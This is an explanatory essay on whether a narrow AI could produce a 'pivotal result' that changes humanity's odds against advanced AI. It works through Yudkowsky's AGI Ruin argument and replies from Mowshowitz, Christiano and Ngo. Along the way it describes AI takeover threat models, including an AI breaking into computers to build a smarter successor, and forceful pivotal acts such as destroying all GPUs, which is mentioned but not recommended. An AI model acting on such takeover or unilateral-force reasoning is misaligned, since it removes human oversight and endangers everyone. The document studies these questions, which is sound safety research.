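# Whether a single result from a narrow AI could greatly improve humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI

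## What would count as a result that changes humanity's prospects?

Relevant limited AI is an open problem in AI safety. The problem is to name a task that an AI could do safely because its abilities are limited, and that would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe from more advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed it in the mid-2010s and later concluded that no such task exists. Others have continued to propose candidates, including mathematical proofs, new drugs and more secure computers.

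The worry is that an AI more capable than people, with goals that nobody intended, could kill everyone or take permanent control. An AI powerful enough to protect humanity from that might also be too powerful to be safe. In the wiki page *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei look for an AI with constraints that make it much safer but leave it able to do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. They give three ways a task might suit such an AI.

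The task's goal might be unusually easy to state. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring way to reach a goal tends to find an extreme one its makers never had in mind. *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a reference website where Yudkowsky wrote many of the AI pages, illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water. If the AI's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so it floods the workplace. Suppose the makers instead give a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

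A precisely specified goal would avoid some of this trouble. Yudkowsky and alexei add the condition that someone must also have found a trustworthy way to build a low-impact AI, meaning one that avoids large side effects of every kind. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the example of telling an AI to paint all cars pink. A safe AI would paint the cars and stop. It would not paint everything else pink to be sure of getting every car, or build painting machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done.

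Another possibility is a task that an AI could do using algorithms people already understand, without improving itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that gets its advantage from sheer computing power, for example by running on one of the largest companies' computer clusters, while people continuously monitor what it is working on. Its makers would have much less reason to fear that a rewritten version would think in ways they could not follow. But they would give up whatever abilities self-improvement could have added, and nobody knows whether an AI under this restriction could reach a useful level before a competitor without it. The makers would also have to do more than intend the restriction. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators, which do arithmetic differently from brains, and an AI might build itself similar aids.

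Or the task might leave the AI very few options. An AI that can act in the physical world has more strategies than anyone can list, so nobody can check them all in advance. A "provability oracle" has almost no options, because it reveals only whether it found a valid proof of a statement chosen beforehand. But those few options must still include an answer that people can trust, that they could not have found otherwise, and that resolves the larger danger from advanced AI.

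### AGI, alignment and oracles

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI in the usual sense, as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. For Yudkowsky's problem, a slightly wider sense is more useful: an AI that is highly capable in one field, such as mathematics or biology, and much less capable elsewhere. A limited AI is one whose makers deliberately restrict its abilities, options or outputs to make it safer, and making it narrow is one way to do this. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the general idea as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to make sure it returns the right answer.

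Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work people can do, across fields. People disagree about where the line falls. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Yudkowsky's problem depends on whether an AI has the abilities it would need to do enormous harm, and much less on whether it is called AGI.

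Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The flooded workplace is a failure of alignment because the AI did what its score rewarded rather than what its makers wanted. Testing gives limited assurance because developers have to do it while the AI is still weak enough to correct, and an AI that behaves well when it has few options may behave differently once it has many. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares this to drawing from one barrel to learn what is in another, which works only to the extent that the two are alike. This problem is much of the appeal of limited AI, since mistakes about an AI's goals matter less if it cannot do great harm.

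An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky has two fictional characters argue over how much safer an oracle is than an AI that acts. Alice proposes building only oracles. Bob replies that an AI able to act in the world could protect people from other AIs, so an oracle must be enough safer to justify giving up this ability. Being only 0.01% safer would not be enough. People could recover the lost usefulness by asking the oracle how to build a powerful machine, or by having it write the code for an AI that acts. But they would then depend on an answer they might be unable to check, and most of the original danger would return.

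### Why one safe AI does not remove the danger

Building a perfectly safe oracle would not by itself save the world, because other companies could still build unsafe AI. A reader raised this objection in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, an online thread in which the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked for suggestions.

In *AGI Ruin*, a MIRI essay, Yudkowsky explains why he expects advanced AI to end in disaster. The chips that AI runs on are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If one developer stops at a weak, safe system, the others can still continue.

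His figures are guesses, but there is some evidence on how fast others catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the most capable systems, depending on the ability. The lag might grow if developers became more secretive or training became much more expensive. At present, one company's restraint can keep comparable abilities from people outside its control for a year at most.

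Yudkowsky and alexei argue that humanity lacks the coordination to choose one kind of AI and keep to it indefinitely, though if everyone built only oracles, the danger from other kinds would go away. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky mentions having written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base. He adds that Earth was never going to do that. This doubt about coordination is a political forecast, and people who expect more of governments will give it less weight. But it explains why Yudkowsky wants the safe AI to produce something that changes what everyone else can do, or what happens when they do it.

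### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky calls such a change a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Earlier writers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes, which make a comparable difference for the worse. Since about 2021 the term has covered only events that decisively settle the matter in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of that.

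An act needs someone to carry it out, whereas an AI working in a single field would typically produce a proof, a design or the formula for a drug. A pivotal result is a single output of this kind that either makes a pivotal act possible or has the same effect by itself. The distinction matters in practice because a drug formula protects nobody until someone tests the drug, manufactures it and persuades people to take it, and any of those steps can fail.

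The definition is deliberately strict. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, a funder offers grants for AI safety. An applicant could write about robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work, which is far easier than working out how to make a smarter-than-human AI safe. To make the paper seem relevant, the applicant could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that this hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. Every step might be true, but growth and international goodwill have so many other causes that the paper would hardly affect anyone's chance of survival.

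The same flaw appears in common-pool arguments, where someone calls a result decisive because it adds to a large pool of good things with many other inputs, such as scientific progress or national wealth. If such arguments counted, nearly any worthwhile research would qualify as pivotal, and people would drift towards projects they already knew how to finish. A strict definition also has a drawback, since it gives no credit to modest but real improvements.

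### The deck of cards

Arbital explains how large an effect has to be by comparing the future of AI to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. A red ace means a good future and a black ace means a disaster. The other cards are the other systems AI developers build along the way, such as chess programs, stock-trading systems and voice assistants. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace comes up or some other card stops the game.

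Most cards do not matter. In a shuffled deck with *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), however many other cards there are. Adding a thousand cards for voice assistants would delay the first ace but would not change its odds of being red. A card that makes the dealing 1% faster or slower does not count either.

A card that changes the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A black ace can still turn up, but the chance of disaster has fallen from 90% to 10%. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% cuts the chance of disaster only from 50% to 49%. Arbital calls it highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game is much the same afterwards. A joker that permanently kept any ace from appearing would matter as much as an ace, but it might not be good to draw, because it would rule out red aces too.

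The comparison treats ordinary cards as if they had no effect on the aces, but a profitable chess program or voice assistant can fund research on more powerful systems. A long enough delay could also be valuable if people used the time to turn black aces into red ones. So the formula is a reason to doubt that a given card matters, but it doesn't prove that the card has no effect.

### Which events qualify

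Arbital sorts a number of possible events by whether they would change the game. Several entries involve a "Task AGI", an AI with general abilities that carries out specific jobs for its users and does not pursue long-term plans of its own. The potential pivotal acts are:

- enhancing human intelligence so far that the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people without enhancement
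- using a limited Task AGI to upload people, that is, to run their minds on computers at speeds closer to an AI's
- using one to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage
- using one to design or deploy nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, that gives its operators a direct route to something else on the list

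Two events are on the borderline:

- a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies
- a gene therapy, in wide use, that brings anyone up to at least the equivalent of an IQ of 120

And these do not qualify:

- curing cancer
- proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers
- a very expensive way to add the equivalent of 5 IQ points, with patchy results in people of high intelligence
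- earning a billion dollars by trading shares
- robotic cars putting professional drivers out of work, with bad central banking and burdensome labour rules making it harder for them to find new jobs

A cure for cancer would not qualify because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged, even though cancer kills about ten million people a year and curing it would be among the greatest achievements in the history of medicine. The two entries about raising intelligence show how much the size of an effect matters. A gain of 5 IQ points does not qualify, a minimum IQ of 120 for everyone might, and producing people much smarter than anyone alive today would, because they might solve problems that no one has been able to solve so far.

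Most of the examples that Arbital lists as pivotal start from an AI with general abilities. Human enhancement is the only one listed without a Task AGI, and Arbital does not say how anyone would achieve it. None of the examples shows a narrow AI producing a pivotal result, so anyone who thinks such a case exists has to supply it.

### A test for the candidates

A candidate has to meet three conditions:

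1. The result would have a large effect on humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI.
2. The AI that produces it is passively safe.
3. People could not get the result soon without AI.

All three appear in one sentence of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky describes what he calls a weak pivotal act and says that none exists. The act would need a very large effect, since it must keep any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.

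A passively safe system is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which he contrasts with a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as people maintain the features that keep it from melting down. An AI that could kill everyone but has good goals is like the reactor. It may never hurt anybody, but its makers must first have solved alignment, and the point of using a narrow AI was to get help before then.

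Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* sets a more lenient standard of safety. An alternative to building an aligned AI only has to open a clear path to a good outcome and be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would be decisively useful. An AI that could do some harm could meet this standard without being passively safe. The stricter condition of passive safety suits a question about narrow AI, because the usual argument for narrow AI is that a system confined to one field could not do much damage even if it tried.

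The result must also be one that people could not soon produce without AI. If scientists could produce a decisive result themselves within a few years, they should start now, and a narrow AI would only save them some time. That time could still be valuable if dangerous AI were close, so "soon" has to mean soon compared with the time left, which nobody knows. A vaccine that would take scientists ten years meets this condition if dangerous AI is three years away, but may not if it is forty years away.

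How large the effect must be is a choice. Arbital counts a gain of 80 percentage points and rejects a gain of one, but gives no rule for the numbers in between. With about eight billion people alive, even one point is worth about 80 million lives on average. Arbital concedes that sorting events into pivotal and non-pivotal would be unnecessary if people could reliably estimate each event's effect. They mostly cannot, and a high threshold protects against wishful estimates because it is much easier to convince oneself of a gain of one point than a gain of fifty.

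The smaller the required improvement, the more results could qualify. Very few could if a result had to stop every dangerous AI project in the world. If raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points is enough, results that close off one important route to catastrophe, or give people several more years to work on alignment, deserve serious attention. If one percentage point is enough, much ordinary safety research might qualify, as might some of the common-pool arguments that the strict definition was meant to exclude.

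## Why do some researchers think no such domain exists?

Yudkowsky's own answer to the open problem is that no task fits it. He argues this in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster that he posted online in 2022. Points 4 to 7 and point 11 concern weak pivotal acts. Put together, they form an argument with four premises:

1. Soon after one developer can build AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to as well.
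2. Preventing all of them from doing so takes great power over the world.
3. An AI that can supply that power is not passively safe.
4. If an act does not need such an AI, people could carry it out today.

Yudkowsky concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts. He argues that any act strong enough to work would require a dangerous AI, and that people wouldn't need to wait for AI to carry out an act that didn't require a dangerous one.

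In the version of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky explains why people lack the power to act now. Other developers do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. To overcome this opposition, people would have to rely on an AI that could do things they were not close to working out themselves. His rough measure of the power required is the ability to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that most advanced AI runs on. He calls this a mild overestimate and does not recommend doing it.

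Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could train such an AI safely. Developers usually train an AI on tasks where failure is cheap, and let it fail, often millions of times, until it improves. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, and other people would notice a failed attempt to destroy every GPU. So the AI would have to practise on cheaper and safer tasks, then apply its skills to something very different. Its good behaviour would also have to carry over, and its developers could not check this beforehand. Yudkowsky knows of no pivotal act that an AI could perform after practising only at a safe level of ability.

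Relaxing the safety standard a little would not make weak pivotal acts viable, because Yudkowsky's standard for a powerful AI is already low. He would accept one that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### The trade-off between safe and useful

Yudkowsky has called the underlying difficulty "safe-vs-useful". His example of a passively safe object is a sponge, but building one would not stop Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI lab, from destroying the world six months later. Giving the sponge more abilities would make it more useful, but he thinks it would stop being safe before it became useful enough to prevent this.

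People often suggest using AI only for some purpose that sounds harmless. According to Yudkowsky, these plans almost always fail in one of two ways. Sometimes the purpose turns out to need powerful and dangerous thinking. More often the purpose is safe, but the restriction binds only the people who accept it. His example is using GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on Twitter to offer scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks this would be "cool", but it would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If someone did stop that laboratory, an open-source group might destroy the world within a year.

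A safe AI with no restriction on its purpose could fail in the same way if it cost too much. A reader commenting on the open problem posed by Yudkowsky and alexei argues that if a safe design cost ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work, somebody would deploy the unsafe one unless people coordinated very well. The reader therefore wants safe systems to be nearly as effective as any unsafe system built with the same technology, even at acquiring resources and influencing politics. A commenter accepts in reply that the right requirement depends on how fast AI advances. An inefficient design would lose if progress were slow and even, but a project that leapt far ahead of all the others could use one because nobody would be close enough to compete.

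The trade-off is a good reason to reject plans that rely on one group's restraint, but a weaker reason to reject a result that works even when other people haven't agreed to anything. A vaccine, for example, protects against a virus whether or not the person who released it has signed a treaty.

### Common-pool arguments

Supporters of a safe task that does nothing to stop other developers may point to an indirect benefit. For instance, a provability oracle would advance mathematics, which can help alignment research. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), an online essay about misuse of the term, quotes Yudkowsky's reply. He expects the oracle's effect on humanity's chances to be small compared with that of the many other inputs to mathematical progress.

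Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that uploads human researchers. There would be no uploads without the AI, so they would not be just one contribution among many. The uploaded researchers could work on alignment unhurried for decades or centuries, instead of rushing to finish in much less time. He thinks this could decide whether we lose nearly everything of value in the future or keep nearly all of it.

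The effect of a single source depends on how many others contribute. Suppose, for illustration, that all progress in mathematics adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, and that a thousand sources contribute equally. Each source then adds 0.02 points, so one more hardly changes the total, even if the reasoning that connects mathematics to survival is correct at every step.

The calculation assumes that the sources are alike, which is sometimes false. An AI that did most of the world's mathematics would count for far more than one source in a thousand. A single missing piece can also be worth far more than its share of the effort if everything else is ready. So Yudkowsky's rejection of common-pool arguments is reasonable as a default, but a candidate can overcome it. Its supporters have to show that the AI would supply most of the pool or remove a particular obstacle, and that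 the benefit would not go equally to people building dangerous AI, who also use mathematics.

Delay raises a similar problem, because it only postpones the danger unless someone has a plan for using the time. The essay on misuse of the term criticizes people for applying "pivotal act" to anything that holds AGI back for a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can qualify if there is such a plan. For example, if the plan is certain to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, then a six-year delay is enough.

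### How quickly would rivals catch up?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AGI Ruin* (2022) replies to Yudkowsky's list point by point and agrees with most of it. Mowshowitz is least convinced by Yudkowsky's expectation that rivals would catch up within two years. He reasons that this would be certain only if there were no deep insights left to find on the way to AGI, or if any new insight would soon leak or occur to other people independently.

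Mowshowitz doubts that other groups would soon rediscover or copy a leading group's breakthrough. People have often missed discoveries they could have made much earlier, and some inventors have tried to tell everyone about an innovation and found that nobody listened. The leading group might also have practical knowledge that its members never wrote down, or be willing to work on a scale that others are not. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky is counting on someone to steal the leader's code, but thieves would need to know what to take and how to use it.

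A longer lead would weaken the case against weak pivotal acts, because the leader would have more time for alignment and would not have to hold its rivals back so soon. The time limit would remain, as Mowshowitz accepts, because a developer that waits always risks having misjudged its rivals. The short lag of today's open-weight models fits Yudkowsky's estimate better than a lasting lead. But that lag reflects the field's current kind of progress, and it is weak evidence about how quickly a fundamentally new method would spread.

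Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's list, largely agrees with him about the politics. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that deciding not to build powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

### Does a result have to overpower anyone?

The premise that preventing dangerous AI takes great power is most convincing if the only way to do it is to force other people to stop. But Yudkowsky himself thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. The textbook would have no power over anybody; the power would come from the aligned AI built with it, which people would by then have reason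 to trust. So a harmless object could be a pivotal result, and the dispute is over whether a weak AI could write enough of such a textbook to matter.

Christiano thinks the search for single decisive acts is misguided and leads to unrealistic stories about the future. In his view, aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger without any one act being pivotal. They could speed up alignment research, and if this produced a cheap enough method, rival developers might adopt it because they also want to keep control of their own systems. They could also demonstrate the danger convincingly, which might change what governments and companies want.

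A third possibility is that they use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Insecure computers are one example. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems includes an AI that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. If other AI systems had already secured those computers, it could break into fewer of them.

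None of this requires power over rivals, but it depends on how other people respond. Developers might ignore an alignment method that made their systems ten times as expensive. Governments might see clear evidence of danger and do nothing useful. In 2019 Christiano thought it about as likely as not that humanity would respond adequately, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

Christiano still thinks politics is a better prospect than force. A company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also impose a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would react. He admits that a political agreement to restrict computing would be an unusual success by historical standards, but gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to human survival. In *pivotal outcomes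 and pivotal processes*, Critch also argues that politically acceptable strategies could secure a good outcome, although Yudkowsky denies that Critch's example is such a strategy.

A very powerful result would be enough for a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky has not shown that a pivotal act requires one. A weaker result could work if it gave other people a reason to change course, or protected them from anyone who did not. Supporters of a weaker result would have to predict what those people would do, which is hard in a different way from designing a machine.

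### Is there a middle range?

Suppose that ability could be measured on a single scale. Let *h* be the most that people can do without AI, *a* the level of ability that an act requires, and *d* the level at which an unaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. A weak pivotal act needs

*h* < *a* < *d*.

Yudkowsky claims that any AI able to perform a pivotal act that people can't perform themselves would already be dangerous.

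Some tasks do fall in the middle range. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes Stockfish, a chess program that pursues victory relentlessly and changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way. It plays far better than any person and threatens nobody. But winning at chess does not protect anyone from advanced AI, and it is still unclear whether any task in the middle range is also pivotal.

People sometimes know how to do what is needed and lack only the time, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests that they fail because they do not know how. A laboratory that can test a thousand molecules a day would need about 2,700 years to test a billion. An AI that predicted the results could shorten this greatly without understanding politics, computer security or human psychology. People have also not done some things that they could do today, such as agreeing on a treaty, and a modest result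 from a narrow AI might make them more willing.

His premises also leave out people working with a weak AI, who might manage something that neither could manage alone. One premise concerns an AI that can supply all the power an act needs, and another concerns people working without such an AI. Mowshowitz raises a version of this objection when he points out that human thinking is not passively safe either. He can imagine people doing all the dangerous thinking in a plan themselves, leaving the AI only the harmless parts. He suspects that some pivotal acts may be much easier than destroying every GPU.

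Christiano expects AI to become very useful, including for alignment, before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. It would begin by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. He thinks that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this would not make the problem go away, since AI systems might fail to solve alignment just as people have.

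Christiano also responds to the argument about training. He expects the first AI systems that carry out impressive projects to learn on small tasks with quick feedback. Developers would then combine these skills in large projects that involve many people at first and fewer over time. No single AI would have to go straight from safe practice to building nanotechnology. People could also check the work along the way, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a result than to produce one.

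Even when checking is easier, it may still be too slow. In the comments on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, an essay by a writer who posts as lc, a defender of Yudkowsky says people might need months or years to understand a design for GPU-destroying nanotechnology well enough to be sure that it would not attack anything else. The same commenter doubts that AI companies in a race would keep people carefully involved. This objection is strongest for complicated machines that act in the world, and weaker for results that people can test in small steps or reject without much loss.

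Gradual progress does not guarantee a middle range either. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough, slow progress only delays the danger. lc points out that the sudden gains in ability Yudkowsky warned of had not arrived by 2026, although companies already used AI heavily in AI research. A commenter replies that danger could appear suddenly even if ability rose steadily. For example, if an AI is harmless until its ability crosses some threshold, and it starts 50 units below that threshold and gains one unit a month, it will look equally harmless for 50 months and then become increasingly dangerous without any jump in ability.

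On these assumptions there is a long middle range in which the AI becomes more useful every month. But tests for danger would give the same reassuring result throughout, so nobody would know when to stop. A narrow AI might avoid this problem if it could keep improving in one field without gaining the other abilities it would need to do harm. Yudkowsky thinks abilities carry over from one field to another too readily for that to happen.

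### What the failed search shows

Yudkowsky says that nobody has found a weak pivotal act, and that this is "not for want of people looking". Mowshowitz agrees that nobody has made one public, despite a lot of searching. But he says that if he had an idea he thought would work, he would not write about it, and that it would certainly fall outside the policies people consider acceptable to discuss. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason. Mowshowitz also says that many failed attempts can be surprisingly weak evidence when the people making them share blind spots.

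How much this matters depends on the chance that someone would have found and published an answer if one existed. Call this chance *q*, and let *p* be a person's initial estimate that a weak pivotal act exists. After a search that produces nothing in public, the estimate should fall to

*p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*).

The strength of this evidence depends on *q*, the chance that we would have heard of such a domain by now if one existed. Someone who starts out 50% confident that one exists and thinks *q* is 90% should drop to about 9% after hearing of none. If *q* is only 30%, they should drop to about 41%. Secrecy and shared blind spots both lower *q*. A hundred people who search independently, each with a 5% chance of success, would almost certainly find the answer. If they all make the same mistaken assumption, they may do little better than one person.

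The history of the idea also suggests a fairly low figure. The essay on misuse of the term dates the Arbital page to 2015, but the essay's writer began hearing people discuss pivotal acts only in 2020, and interest grew after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. The writer suspects that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition. When Yudkowsky said in 2022 that no weak pivotal act exists, the idea had been widely discussed for about two years, and many participants may not have known exactly what they were looking for.

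Christiano makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's general pessimism about alignment. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Christiano thinks this failure is weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He argues that society has put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

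Secrecy is a better explanation for some missing ideas than for others. People would have good reason to hide a plan that involved force or deception, but much less reason to hide a promising use of AI to find a drug, prove a theorem or secure computers, since many people would have to know about the result for it to do any good. The public record is therefore more informative about peaceful candidates. Even where secrecy is likely, it only weakens the evidence against weak pivotal acts, because nobody can evaluate an unpublished plan. Mowshowitz mostly agrees that weak systems will not be enough, although he hopes that someone will find a way.

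The failed search matters less to Yudkowsky than to someone who starts out undecided, because he sees no reason why a weak pivotal act should exist. Someone who initially gives a 10% chance that one exists, and thinks *q* is 30%, ends at about 7%, which is a small change. For such a person, the case against a weak pivotal act depends mainly on the claims about power and danger.

### MIRI's position since 2025

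MIRI's later version of *AGI Ruin* replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7 but keeps the conclusion that no weak ones exist. MIRI's recommendations have changed more. In *The Problem*, it asks governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, but they believe a strong enough policy response could avert the catastrophe.

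This is compatible with the original argument. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by powerful developers would only postpone the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In the 2022 list, though, he looked to a developer using a powerful AI to stop everyone else, whereas MIRI now looks to governments. A narrow AI could help governments do this without overpowering anyone. It might supply evidence that persuades them to act, or a way for them to check that others are keeping an agreement.

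A participant in the 2026 debate notes that MIRI has nearly won the argument among technical experts that the danger is real. The participant argues that MIRI still needs these experts to agree that an indefinite worldwide halt is a better plan than trying as hard as possible to align AI.

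## Can an AI be very capable in one field and weak in others?

People looking for a pivotal result assume that an AI can be superhuman in the one field where they need it and harmless everywhere else. Yudkowsky doubts that this is possible at the level of capability such a result would require. In September 2021 he discussed the question online with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became good at taking it over.

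### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that can drive only red cars. Its makers could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not make it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because nearly everything it learned from the red cars would also work on the blue ones.

Yudkowsky thinks many abilities that look unrelated have much in common. People prove theorems with the same kind of brain that their ancestors used to chip stone handaxes and deal with one another. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, yet people design cars. So he expects that an AI trained to be good enough at a hard intellectual task could pick up methods that also work for manipulating people. The economist Robin Hanson had once argued against him that developers would have to train AI separately for many fields. In response,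 Yudkowsky cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which handled many subjects with a simpler design than even he had expected.

Human evolution is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI must be broadly capable to be good at mathematics. A reader of the exchange pointed out that evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so they had to do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes. That would be true even if mathematics could be done without those abilities. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI on mathematics directly.

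Ngo focused more on goals than on breadth. In his view, people seek power largely because they evolved in harsh conditions that rewarded it. An AI trained only to answer questions would gain nothing from long-term plans, so it might never develop them. GPT-3 seemed to him an example, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks but lost coherence in longer work. He imagined an AI that could run experiments for hours or days and interpret the results very well, but would forget what it was doing after a month because nobody had trained it to keep track for that long.

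Yudkowsky replied that an ability can extend well beyond its training. As he remembered it, developers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it also worked on passages of 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, but a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little.

### Shallow patterns and deep problem-solving

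Yudkowsky explained GPT-3 as having memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns. A shallow pattern works on cases like the ones it came from but fails on slightly different ones. Deep problem-solving is a search for whatever actions lead to a chosen result, so it keeps working when circumstances change. He gave the example of an AI that can multiply 27 by 18 but cannot find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He immediately admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown those two skills to be very close together.

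A system built from shallow patterns might be superhuman in one field and useless in the rest. Yudkowsky thought this was plausible for formal mathematics. A neural network could recognise promising steps, while a separate search program, like the one in Google DeepMind's board-game AI AlphaZero, supplied the direction. He was less hopeful about natural science, where an AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to decide between them. An AI that only interpreted data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, would be safer, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this.

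Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed most about how capable anyone could make a narrow AI. Yudkowsky usually treats the difference between a "village idiot" and "Einstein" as very small, but here he thought it mattered. He thought an AI at the village idiot's level, trained only on fields like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo answered that evolution did very little to make people good at science, so Einstein's level should be much easier to reach in science than in seizing power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who do not know what the two abilities have in common will keep overestimating how much they can improve scientific ability alone.

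Ngo thought ignorance could also mislead in the opposite direction, because people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see could also hear. He also said he had not had much luck explaining the deep similarities to others. An outsider therefore has little except the systems people have built to check his claim against.

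### Specialised and general systems

AlphaFold, the best-known narrow system in science, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, much faster than a laboratory could measure it. Google DeepMind trained the second version on about 170,000 known protein structures and large collections of protein sequences. AlphaFold cannot write a sentence or plan an experiment, and more accurate predictions would not change that.

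AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, is close to the mathematician that Yudkowsky described. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search modelled on AlphaZero's explores the most promising steps. The team first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 steps from human proofs, and finally by trial and error on about 80 million problems. Its score depends only on what happens in Lean. It loses a point for every step, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

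At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that were not about geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it matched the score of a silver medallist, though it needed days of computation. It can do almost nothing outside formal mathematics, because its only outputs are steps in a Lean proof. But a laboratory that had given up general AI could not have built AlphaProof in the same way, because a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, turned about a million problems in ordinary language into the 80 million that AlphaProof practised on.

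Dedicated provers have improved since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that work in Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to check prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Some of these systems depend on general models. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, relies on Anthropic's Claude, which it connects to tools for working in Lean.

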